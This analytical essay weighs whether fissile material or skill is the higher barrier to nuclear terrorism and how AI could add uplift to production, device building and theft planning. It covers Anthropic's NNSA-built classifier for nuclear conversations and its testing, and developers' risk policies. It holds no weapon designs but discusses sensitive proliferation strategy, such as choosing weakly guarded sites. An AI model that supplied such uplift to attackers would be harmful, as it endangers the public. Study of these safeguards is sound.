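The wording of the assessments became more confident between 1977 and 2001, although nobody had seen a terrorist group try to build a device in that time. Some of the change is reasonable, because more information had become public and the attacks of 11 September had shown how carefully a terrorist group could plan. But the assessments are not independent evidence, because later studies draw on earlier ones and some people contributed to more than one. Mark chaired the task force on weapons that advised the Office of Technology Assessment in 1977. Its members included Robert Selden of the Nth Country Experiment and Theodore Taylor, who was also one of Mark's co-authors in 1987.

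These experts knew more about the subject than anyone who publicly disagreed with them, so their agreement deserves a lot of weight on the physics. They were less able to judge how a frightened group in a rented building would cope. Experts can also forget how much of a job depends on skills they no longer notice they have.

Bunn and Wier answer two critics. In 1998 Karl-Heinz Kamp, a German security analyst, argued that if Iraq had failed with vast resources, a small terrorist group could hardly do better. The security chief of Russia's atomic agency went further and said that terrorists could not make a device even if they had the material. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions on producing material, which a group with stolen HEU would not have to do. They add that both critics were thinking of a safe and reliable military weapon, whereas a terrorist group would settle for a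 crude one that endangered its makers. The reply about Iraq is right, but it is not evidence that terrorists would be competent, because Iraq never had enough HEU to find out how good its own bomb designers were.

Their positive evidence includes a demonstration for the Senate. Senator Joe Biden had asked the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists with nuclear material could make a crude bomb, and they said yes. A few months later they built one, without the nuclear material, from parts anybody could legally buy, and took it to a secure Senate hearing room. Buying the parts is evidently not much of an obstacle. But the builders were professionals at the best-equipped weapons laboratories in the world, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what amateurs could do.

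Bunn and Wier also cite a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb for a term paper in the 1970s. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave him an A, and the government classified the paper. Wellerstein notes that critics objected to both student designs and the Nth Country design because nobody could be confident they would work.

Money does not seem to be the obstacle either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the physicist Peter Zimmerman and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that a terrorist bomb project would cost about $5.4 million, including the uranium. Several terrorist groups have had that much. But the estimate assumes that the group can find a seller with enough HEU, and the record of seizures suggests that this is the difficult part.

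Estimates of how many groups have the skill vary widely. In 2001 the UN's Terrorism Prevention Office warned that about 130 groups could develop a home-made bomb if they obtained HEU or plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Bunn assumes two in his model. The UN figure is hard to believe, because few terrorist groups have ever employed a working physicist. If it were right, lack of material would be almost the only thing preventing a nuclear attack. Bunn and Wier limit their own claim to a "well organized and sophisticated" group and rank a nuclear attack among the most difficult that terrorists could attempt.

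### Skills that are not in the library

The most serious argument that the experts are too pessimistic comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at Edinburgh who interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that making nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and pass on in person. They say that if all the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted one would have to repeat much of the original learning, even with every textbook intact.

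Their evidence is mostly historical. Early in the Manhattan Project, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. As Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took longer still to copy the bomb, even with several scientists who had worked on the original.

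Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, reports that after the US government founded Livermore in 1952, the laboratory's first two tests failed, even though its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis also reports that an American laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

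Written instructions were not enough in these examples. The examples are weaker evidence about terrorists, because everyone in them wanted something better than a crude device. Livermore's staff failed partly because they insisted on novel designs and materials. A designer with ten years of training can predict how a small change will affect a sophisticated warhead, but a terrorist group would not need that skill.

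The Soviet delay is also ambiguous, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to make plutonium. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, only a few months after it had enough plutonium for one. Similarly, Dennis notes that the United States could not have had enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb before January 1946. In both countries, the designers were more or less ready by the time the material arrived. The supply of material limited how soon the first two nuclear powers could build bombs, but only because thousands of skilled people had spent years preparing to use it.

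Pakistan may be the closest test of what happens when somebody receives the material from outside. According to news reports that Dennis considers plausible but unconfirmed, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough HEU for two weapons. He thinks this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build the design. If so, a state with a design, material and trained staff could not simply assemble a bomb. But Pakistan wanted an arsenal based on its own uranium, and it may have seen no reason to hurry with the first two weapons.

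MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. They write that their research does not exclude "a crude nuclear device" put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and they think South Africa did this to some extent. Many writers who cite them as evidence against the risk of nuclear terrorism leave out this concession.

Dennis thinks a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but rarely stops it altogether. Delay is a bigger problem for terrorists than for governments. A government can carry on after losing three years to trial and error, but police in several countries may be looking for a group with stolen HEU.

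The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that has not been "and perhaps cannot" be put into words. Some skills, like riding a bicycle, are hard to describe, while others have just never been written down. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, for which each laboratory at first relied on the one technician who could make it work. Later, anyone could buy a machine to do it. He describes no such change for nuclear weapons, where secrecy laws and the lack of a civilian market discourage it. Still, a judgement from 1995 about how much has to be learned by hand need not hold for ever, and AI could in principle reduce that amount.

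### One plot, many chances to fail

Bunn and Maslin concede that a nuclear plot would offer "many chances for the effort to fail", in the version of their paper on the Belfer Center's website. Michael Levi, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this the central point of his book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He pointed out that within a single plot the terrorists have to get every step right, so the defenders need only one thing to go wrong. This is the reverse of the common saying that terrorists have to be lucky only once whereas defenders have to be lucky every time.

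Both sayings are correct, since defenders have to stop every plot but can stop each one at any stage. Levi's version means that no single defence has to be very good. Five independent obstacles that each stop only a fifth of plots would together stop about two-thirds of them. Levi also thought analysts had focused too much on a flawless enemy. Real groups make mistakes, and one that expects to fail may prefer to spend its people and money on an ordinary attack.

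Levi's argument makes it less important to identify one main barrier, because several moderate difficulties can together stop a plot even when none would be enough alone. It does not imply that material is easy to get or that skill is the harder part. The difficulties also interact. For example, a group that lacks an expert can recruit one, but a larger team is harder to keep secret.

Mueller emphasizes this last point most. Several of the twenty barriers in his chain concern recruiting people and keeping them quiet. A rough calculation shows why the size of the team matters. It assumes that each member independently has a 2% chance per year of giving the plot away by talking, defecting or attracting the police. The 2% figure is invented.

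| Team | Time needed | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 1 year | 90% |
| 5 people | 3 years | 74% |
| 20 people | 1 year | 67% |
| 20 people | 3 years | 30% |

Bunn and Wier think the group might be as small as one al-Qaeda cell and the work fairly quick, which matches the top row of the table. Mueller's view is closer to the bottom row. Much of their disagreement about the odds is therefore about how many people and how much time the job takes. Tacit knowledge affects both, because a team without experience needs either more time or more people.

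Historical cases support each side. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed South Africa's programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small, secret and protected by a government. But Bunn and Wier observe that the building where South Africa assembled its weapons looked like an ordinary warehouse. They also doubt that a group would need a friendly government. In 2004 CIA director George Tenet counted about fifty areas that no central government consistently controlled, and he thought terrorist groups were thriving in up to half of them. A lawless region would help a group avoid the police, but it is an unattractive place for a skilled engineer to live and work.

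### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Only two terrorist groups are known to have made a serious effort to get nuclear weapons.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaeda |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Assets of perhaps $1 billion | About $30 million a year before 2001, for everything |
| People | Tens of thousands of followers, including science graduates | Few scientists of its own, some Pakistani help |
| Main period of effort | About 1992 to 1995 | Early 1990s to about 2003 |
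| Safe place to work | Its own compounds in Japan | Afghanistan, until late 2001 |
| How far it got | Uranium prospecting and enquiries in Russia | Tests of ordinary explosives and attempts to buy weapons |
| Fissile material obtained | None known | None known |

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything a terrorist group would want. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected a nuclear war and wanted his followers to have weapons of their own. The cult recruited young scientists from good Japanese universities and had a large following in Russia just after the Soviet collapse. Japanese police were slow to investigate it because it was a registered religion. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member, visited Russia many times, and his notes included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead, but nobody is known to have sold him one.

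The cult's other plan was to mine uranium on its land in Australia, but it had no enrichment plant to make the ore usable. Lack of material stopped Aum in the narrow sense, but the plan also showed poor judgement, because in the same years amateurs were stealing HEU from Russian buildings and failing to find a buyer.

Aum's other weapons programmes suggest what it might have done with fissile material. As far as investigators could establish, its attempts to spread biological agents hurt nobody. It did make nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But the gas was impure, and the cult's plant for making it in quantity never worked as intended, even though Aum was rich and had trained chemists, its own buildings and years of freedom from the police. An estimate of *b* for Aum should probably be well below Bunn's 40%, though an improvised nuclear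 device that worked badly could still kill thousands of people.

Al-Qaeda tried for longer, and the evidence about it is more contradictory. A former member told an American court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. In the weeks before the attacks of 11 September, bin Laden met the two Pakistani nuclear scientists. After the attacks, according to Bunn and colleagues, a special CIA team found that al-Qaeda had a focused nuclear programme run by Abdel Aziz al-Masri, who reported directly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command. A Pakistani network that included a former commander of the country's main spy agency had been helping. The group had also carried out what Bunn and colleagues call "crude but sensible" tests of conventional explosives in the Afghan desert.

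Mueller argues the opposite. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History summarises his evidence that al-Qaeda set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. If that was the entire budget, the nuclear programme can hardly have been serious. The museum also quotes al-Zawahiri as calling the project "wasted time and effort". Bunn and Wier, however, connect a very similar remark to the group's attempt to make nerve gas using only its own people. On that reading, al-Qaeda knew it lacked expertise, which would explain why it then looked for help in Pakistan.

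Both accounts could be true if the leaders cared about a nuclear weapon but had few people capable of working on one. In 2006, Bunn and Wier themselves judged the sophistication of the nuclear effort to be "rather modest". The more alarming account in Bunn's 2016 report relies heavily on later publications by former intelligence officials, including Tenet's memoir. Those officials had seen secret files but also had reasons to emphasise a threat they had spent years fighting.

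The invasion of Afghanistan took away al-Qaeda's base. CSBA judged that this made the group much less capable of a nuclear attack, and that its regional affiliates and home-grown imitators were unlikely to have the knowledge, resources or discipline for one. But it worried that al-Qaeda's leaders were recovering in Pakistan. They still wanted a bomb, since they tried to buy what they believed were Russian nuclear weapons in 2002 and 2003 and obtained a religious ruling that allowed nuclear attacks on American civilians. Their attempts to buy finished weapons may mean that they had given up hope of making one.

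Neither group's experience shows whether terrorists with enough material could build a device, because neither group got any. Even Bunn and Wier, two of the strongest believers in the danger, say that nothing known about either group suggests it had assembled the capabilities needed. This fits poorly with the intelligence agencies' judgement that a crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities. The agencies may have been guessing that al-Qaeda could recruit the right people once it had the material, rather than describing the staff it had.

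### Which barrier is higher

The two cases also show that a lack of skill lowers a group's chance of getting material as well as its chance of using it. A buyer who cannot tell HEU from scrap will pay swindlers, and the officers who might sell him the real thing will not take him seriously. Bunn and colleagues make this point about the Islamic State, whose year-long search for "red mercury" suggested that the people involved had no nuclear expertise. When a group fails to buy a bomb, an observer may credit good security at Russian sites, even though the group's own ignorance was partly responsible.

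For the great majority of terrorist groups, skill is probably a higher barrier than fissile material. They have no scientists and no experience of managing a technical project. If they were given HEU, they would most likely hurt themselves, get caught or try to sell it. They also almost never try to get fissile material, so they contribute little to the risk.

The groups that contribute most to the risk are the few with money, patience and some technical staff, and for them the order of the obstacles may be reversed. According to Bunn and colleagues, the Islamic State in 2016 had more money than al-Qaeda ever had and was better able to recruit experts. Unlike many terrorist groups, it could also manage large, long-term projects. A military faction that broke away with part of a state's fissile material might also have the scientists, so its main problems would be secrecy and time.

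Selden, who had designed a bomb from library books, thought decades later that a terrorist group could do the same if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Wellerstein doubts that three new graduates could do it, but allows that three physicists with more experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might. Both think the result depends on the group's expertise, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

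The critics are right that material is not the only barrier, and Bunn does not claim that it is. But they have not shown that a capable group with enough material would fail, and nobody has the evidence needed to show it. For a group able to get the material, a reasonable range for *b* might run from a few per cent to Bunn's 40%. If *b* is 40%, material is the tighter constraint only if the chance of getting it is below 40%, and nearly everyone accepts that it is. If *b* is a few per cent, which constraint is tighter depends on whether the chance of getting material is one in five or one in fifty, and the record of known attempts is too short to settle that.

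Governments can control fissile material more directly than skill, whichever is scarcer. They own nearly all of the material, and they can add guards or remove it from a building without first identifying any terrorists. They cannot withdraw physics that has been in libraries for decades or prevent a competent engineer from joining a terrorist group. The police can break up a group, but only after they notice it. Aum made nerve gas in its own compound, and the police did not stop the group before it released the gas in a subway.

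## What AI could change about production and skill

Anyone can already read the physics of nuclear weapons in a textbook, so an AI system that only repeats the textbook gives a terrorist group little. A system could help more by answering follow-up questions, finding the mistake in a calculation, or doing the work of a specialist the group failed to recruit. Researchers use the word *uplift* for the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using AI. A group might get uplift in producing its own fissile material, or in building a device from material it already has. Uplift in production would weaken the case for guarding existing stocks more, because that case assumes that only governments can make new material.

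### A model of hiding and finding

The most detailed model of AI's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison of Yale and Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute. (David Allison is a different person from Graham Allison, the Harvard scholar who warned of nuclear terrorism in 2004.) They ask how easily a government could build a bomb in secret. One number, P, represents how well a government can hide a weapons programme with the help of AI, 3D printing and better simulation. Another, D, represents how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find it. The Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

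RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. Allison and Herzog chose these values, which are on an arbitrary scale, to reflect the common view among specialists that secret programmes are now hard to hide.

Companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons, so P then grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. In the standard case, D gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest early and heavily, and D gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

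The model converts the index into a chance of detection, which never falls below 10%. It assumes a 5% chance each year that some government starts a secret programme, based on ten technically advanced states with a 0.5% chance each. In a variant, more governments are tempted to try once hiding is far ahead of detection, and the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold.

Three speeds of AI progress, combined with the two detection cases, give six scenarios. The table shows the simulated chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years, with and without opportunism.

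| AI progress | P doubles every | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI improves slowly. If AI's contribution doubles every seven months, the same spending barely reduces the risk unless the analysis includes opportunism, and even then the risk stays above 50%. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves quickly, governments would have to restrict the technology itself, for example through export controls on powerful AI models, or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

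They warn that the index is meant to organise thinking, not to forecast, and the equations support this. With a fixed rate of attempts, the modelled risk is close to zero while detection leads, then rises sharply to about 0.045 undetected programmes a year once hiding leads. The three results for standard detection therefore mostly reflect how much of the decade remains after hiding takes the lead (about 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years). The date when hiding takes the lead depends on starting values and growth rates that nobody has measured.

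Some of the results are fragile. In the Limited scenario, the moonshot cuts the risk to 0.3% partly because the simulation stops after ten years. If it continued without further upgrades, hiding would overtake detection about four months later. The model also makes detection practically certain today, although Allison and Herzog meant to match an IAEA target of about 90%. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of about 6%.

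The model's main limitation for nuclear terrorism is that it covers only states. All the attempts come from governments that already know how to make fissile material, and any programme that stays hidden counts as a success. The equations don't represent a group that tries to make HEU and fails, as terrorists probably would. The model is still indirectly relevant, because each secret state programme would create another stock of fissile material, outside international inspection, that terrorists might steal.

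### Montgomery's case for a small effect

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects new technologies to make little net difference to the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the adoption of a technology into four stages: users gain access to it, put it to work, and reorganise their existing programme around it, and then other governments react. Most failures come after the first stage. To benefit from a new technology, a country needs what Montgomery calls *absorption capacity*: trained people, money, tacit knowledge and an organisation that can experiment and learn from mistakes.

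His main example is A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The plans Khan took from Urenco were incomplete and described a design the company had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to finish its version, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers inherited the same difficult design and bought the same parts, which showed intelligence agencies what to look for. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation. North Korea fits his account less well because it chose a better design and soon made the parts itself, though he points out that its first test in 2006 used plutonium.

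Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases involve demanding hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already everywhere and most states have people who use it well. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. They are right that a chatbot is much easier to learn to use than a centrifuge. AI could also address one of the problems in the Khan case, since stolen plans don't include the designers' reasons for their choices, which a capable AI system might work out.

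However, a group that can use a chatbot still has to learn to run a plant. In Iraq and Libya, the rulers caused much of the trouble, and better technical advice would not have changed how they ran their programmes. Montgomery's essay discusses AI mainly as a tool for finding secret programmes and barely considers it as a substitute for missing experts, the use that worries Allison and Herzog most.

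### What AI cannot supply

Some of what a production programme needs is information, and AI could provide much of it. The rest is equipment, material and time.

| Requirement | What AI could contribute | What the group would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Explanations, calculations, checking | Someone able to spot wrong answers |
| Trained staff | Teaching, help in finding faults | People with practical experience |
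| Specialised equipment | General design and planning help | Controlled goods, or a factory to make them |
| Ore and a chemical plant | Little | Nearly everything |
| Time in a safe place | A smaller team, fewer delays | Months or years of undisturbed work |

The best public evidence on whether AI can substitute for specialists comes from biology. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's September report on safety tests of its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Some teams included a specialist in plant disease, and others had only general biologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

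In the same round of tests, other reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while less knowledgeable users carried them forward. A terrorist group that needs AI to replace its missing experts is therefore also the least able to check the answers. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, so this weakness may not remain a reliable obstacle for long.

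Like the Nth Country Experiment, the exercise ended with a plan on paper. AI assistance is probably more useful in biology, because someone with a microbe can grow more of it, whereas a producer of HEU has to process a large quantity of uranium to get a small quantity of product, however good the advice. Allison and Herzog accept this, and put a ceiling on P because, even with superintelligent design tools, "throughput and material constraints bound capabilities".

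AI and 3D printing together might ease the equipment problem. The Stimson Center warns that digital design files are hard to detect and regulate, and that existing export controls leave critical gaps. Montgomery is less worried, and knows of no evidence that 3D printing has so far increased the risk of weapons of mass destruction spreading to states or other groups. Operators need considerable skill and costly machines, and governments already control some of the materials. A plant built from printed parts would give off as much heat as any other, so satellites could still help find it.

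AI would have to make production much more likely to succeed to have a large effect on the overall chance of getting material. Suppose one in ten attempts to get material is an attempt to produce it, and AI raises the chance that production succeeds from 1% to 10%. In Bunn's example, where theft and the other existing routes succeed 20% of the time, the overall chance rises only from 18% to 19%. If those routes succeed just 2% of the time, it rises by nearly half, from 1.9% to 2.8%. AI-assisted production would therefore matter more if stocks were well guarded. But a 10% success rate would be remarkable for a group in hiding, given that Libya failed with ready-made equipment and a state's budget.

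A government in Libya's position would gain far more from AI than a terrorist group would, because Libya mainly lacked qualified people, a shortage AI could do the most to relieve.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The concern is that AI could give a group that already has fissile material the weapons expertise it lacks. An AI company cannot easily test for this alone, because it is not allowed to know which answers contain secrets. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), President Biden called on the Department of Energy and other agencies that October to run safety tests of AI models in classified settings.

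Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Anthropic's Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that people without access to classified information could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and announced it in August 2025. The classifier is meant to separate questions about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

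The NNSA and Anthropic couldn't give each other real examples, because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They instead tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct.

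Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use almost none are, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose one conversation in a million is a genuine attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real case. The test included only about eighty harmless prompts, too few to measure an error rate that low.

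The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told about it. This is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, and a real plotter might be more careful.

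Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier does much. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that she calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

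She is right that a model cannot leak a document it has never seen, but it could in principle help someone reason from public sources. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked from public sources, without access to secrets, and produced a design that impressed at least some weapons experts. Her objection is stronger against any suggestion that the classifier is what prevents terrorists from building a bomb. The classifier can at most withhold one kind of help, which a group without fissile material could not use anyway.

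Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect guns and ordinary explosives, which terrorists use to kill thousands of people every year. Some groups already consult AI about conventional attacks. Brobst still wants the companies to guard against nuclear misuse, but to give conventional threats similar weight.

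The classifier also covers only Anthropic's models. The company has offered its approach to other developers, but people can run openly released models on their own computers, where no company monitors the conversation. Anthropic's cooperation with the government has become less certain. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and that this might affect the joint nuclear work.

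### Nuclear risk in developers' own assessments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In February 2026, six months after announcing the classifier, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy, and its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it formally tracks to a list for further research.

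Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The company chose them by asking how likely and how damaging each threat was, and whether AI clearly added to it. It gave lower priority to kinds of attack that had been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there was a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

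Nuclear terrorism meets these criteria poorly because it has never happened and, if material is the main barrier, AI adds little to the risk. The lack of precedent is a weak reason on its own to give it low priority, since nobody has caused a catastrophe with a newly designed pathogen either, and that is one of the four priorities. The better reason is that AI seems more likely to remove the main obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons.

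The September 2026 system card reports many chemical and biological tests but no nuclear ones. It concludes that the model could not automate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development, but the evidence concerns the speed of Anthropic's own AI research, which is a poor guide to nuclear engineering. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Nuclear weapons are not among them, either because few people tried to misuse the models this way or because the company did not notice them.

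Results from the government's tests would be better evidence, because the NNSA knows what a weapon requires. Anthropic's account of the partnership describes how the two sides built the classifier but gives no results from the year of testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether developers have given nuclear risk less attention because the tests were reassuring.

### When extra skill would matter

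Extra skill can raise the risk only until a group that has fissile material is certain to build a device. If such a group already has a 40% chance of succeeding, which is Bunn's figure, more skill could multiply the risk by at most 2.5. If the chance is 3%, the limit is about 33. AI would fall short of either limit, because a group with perfect knowledge could still have an accident or attract the police.

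Help with the design might matter least. In the invented example of a capable team, a design certain to be sound raised the chance of building a device only from 23% to 25%. Reducing the number of people and the time required could matter more. If each member has a 2% chance per year of giving the plot away, a team of 20 working for three years has a 30% chance of staying secret. If AI let ten people finish in 18 months, the chance would be 74%. On the other hand, a group that uses a commercial AI system leaves a record of its questions with a company that may be looking for such questions.

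The scarcity of fissile material is no longer reassuring if the material is already loose. Suppose again that there are two attempts a decade and a 70% chance of delivering a finished device, and that AI raises the chance of building one from 3% to 30%, which would be an extreme amount of uplift.

| Chance of getting material | Attacks per decade without AI | Attacks per decade with AI | One extra attack every |
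|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 1,300 years |
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 130 years |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 26 years |

AI multiplies the risk by ten in every row, but it adds fifty times as many attacks in the last row as in the first. If a nuclear-armed state collapsed, or a military faction seized part of its stock, the safeguards on AI systems would suddenly matter much more. They would be hard to strengthen in time, because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been openly released.

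More skill could also lead to more attempts and make groups harder to swindle. If Kemp, Lyman and their co-authors are right about HALEU, expertise would also help anyone who stole that commercial fuel.

### Power for data centres

AI could affect the supply of fissile material even if no terrorist ever used AI, because the data centres that run it need a great deal of electricity and technology companies want some of that electricity to come from nuclear reactors. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that the share would nearly double by 2030.

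In October 2024 Google agreed to buy power from reactors that the start-up Kairos Power plans to build, with a total capacity of 500 megawatts by 2035. That same week Amazon invested in another developer, X-energy, and set a goal of more than 5,000 megawatts by 2039. Both designs use HALEU. A reactor of X-energy's type needs very roughly five tonnes of fuel a year for every 1,000 megawatts, so meeting Amazon's goal alone would take about 25 tonnes of HALEU a year. That is more than three times the weight of all the weapons-usable material that the removal programmes took from over 100 facilities.

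The comparison exaggerates the danger, both because most of the removed material was HEU and because specialists still disagree about whether a terrorist could use HALEU in a weapon. But if the critics are right, AI's demand for electricity would help spread weapons-usable material through ordinary commerce, under security rules that never require the strictest protection for it.

Separated plutonium is a more certain concern, though its link to AI is looser. In May 2025, Trump halted the programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and, on the same day, ordered the Department of Energy to support advanced reactors for AI data centres. Oklo, one of the five companies now negotiating for nearly 20 tonnes of that plutonium, hopes to sell power to data centres. The plutonium already exists, so the plan would move it to more places without adding to the total. The total would grow only if companies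 also began to reprocess spent fuel, as some reactor developers hope to do.

Much of the nuclear power that technology companies have bought so far does not add to the risks from HALEU or reprocessing. Microsoft's 2024 agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, involves a conventional plant that runs on low-enriched uranium, and the United States does not reprocess the spent fuel from such plants. Governments already wanted HALEU reactors before the AI boom, and the boom has added to that demand. Few of the new reactors will run before the 2030s, so regulators have some time to settle the security rules for HALEU before companies are shipping it by the tonne.

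## What AI could change about theft and protection

Help with stealing fissile material would be more dangerous than advice on building a bomb, because it would weaken the main barrier directly.

### The 2025 meetings

The most direct work on AI and theft comes from meetings that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. People from AI companies met international nuclear security experts online in July and October 2025, and the organisers also consulted experts from both fields separately. The Forum paid for the meetings. Lackner, a former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara, who has worked on similar projects in the AI industry, wrote up the results as independent research.

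The participants discussed which AI capabilities would most help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, how assessing this risk differs from assessing risks to other infrastructure, which safeguards would work best, and who could apply them. They considered only the theft of Category I material and sabotage serious enough to harm people outside the site. They did not consider flaws in the AI systems that nuclear sites use. VCDNP's *AI and Security of the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) describes an earlier Canadian-funded workshop that considered attacks on those systems and on suppliers.

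The experts thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) calls AI a possible "accelerant". The concerns are broadly that AI could help attackers combine scattered public information, deceive or recruit staff, and carry out cyberattacks. Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying it out. The experts expected AI to help most with the first two, which depend on information. They expected it to help less with carrying out a theft, because someone would probably still have to get into the most dangerous sites.

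These are expert opinions, and nobody at the meetings tested how much better a group plans with AI than without it. Some participants pointed out that software could search large amounts of data long before the latest models. The Forum hopes to design tests that need no classified information. Until somebody runs them, "accelerant" could mean that a plot takes 10% less time or that many more groups become capable of one.

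Scott Roecker, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on securing nuclear materials, is more alarmed. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, he lists AI as one of five trends making the threat worse, along with new extremist groups and the spread of nuclear power. He thinks AI could let terrorists attack nuclear sites with "unprecedented precision and sophistication". He cites no case of this, but the Vienna experts had not ruled it out for future models. The evidence for his other four trends is stronger.

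### Why the choice of target matters

AI would help thieves mainly with choosing and planning, and a better choice of target could matter a great deal if some sites are much weaker than others. In an invented example where 99 sites each give thieves a 2% chance of success and one neglected site gives them a 50% chance, identifying the neglected site would raise their chance of success from about 2.5%, the average for a site chosen at random, to 50%.

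| How the group chooses | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.5% |
| Finds the weak site one time in ten, otherwise picks a strong one | 6.8% |
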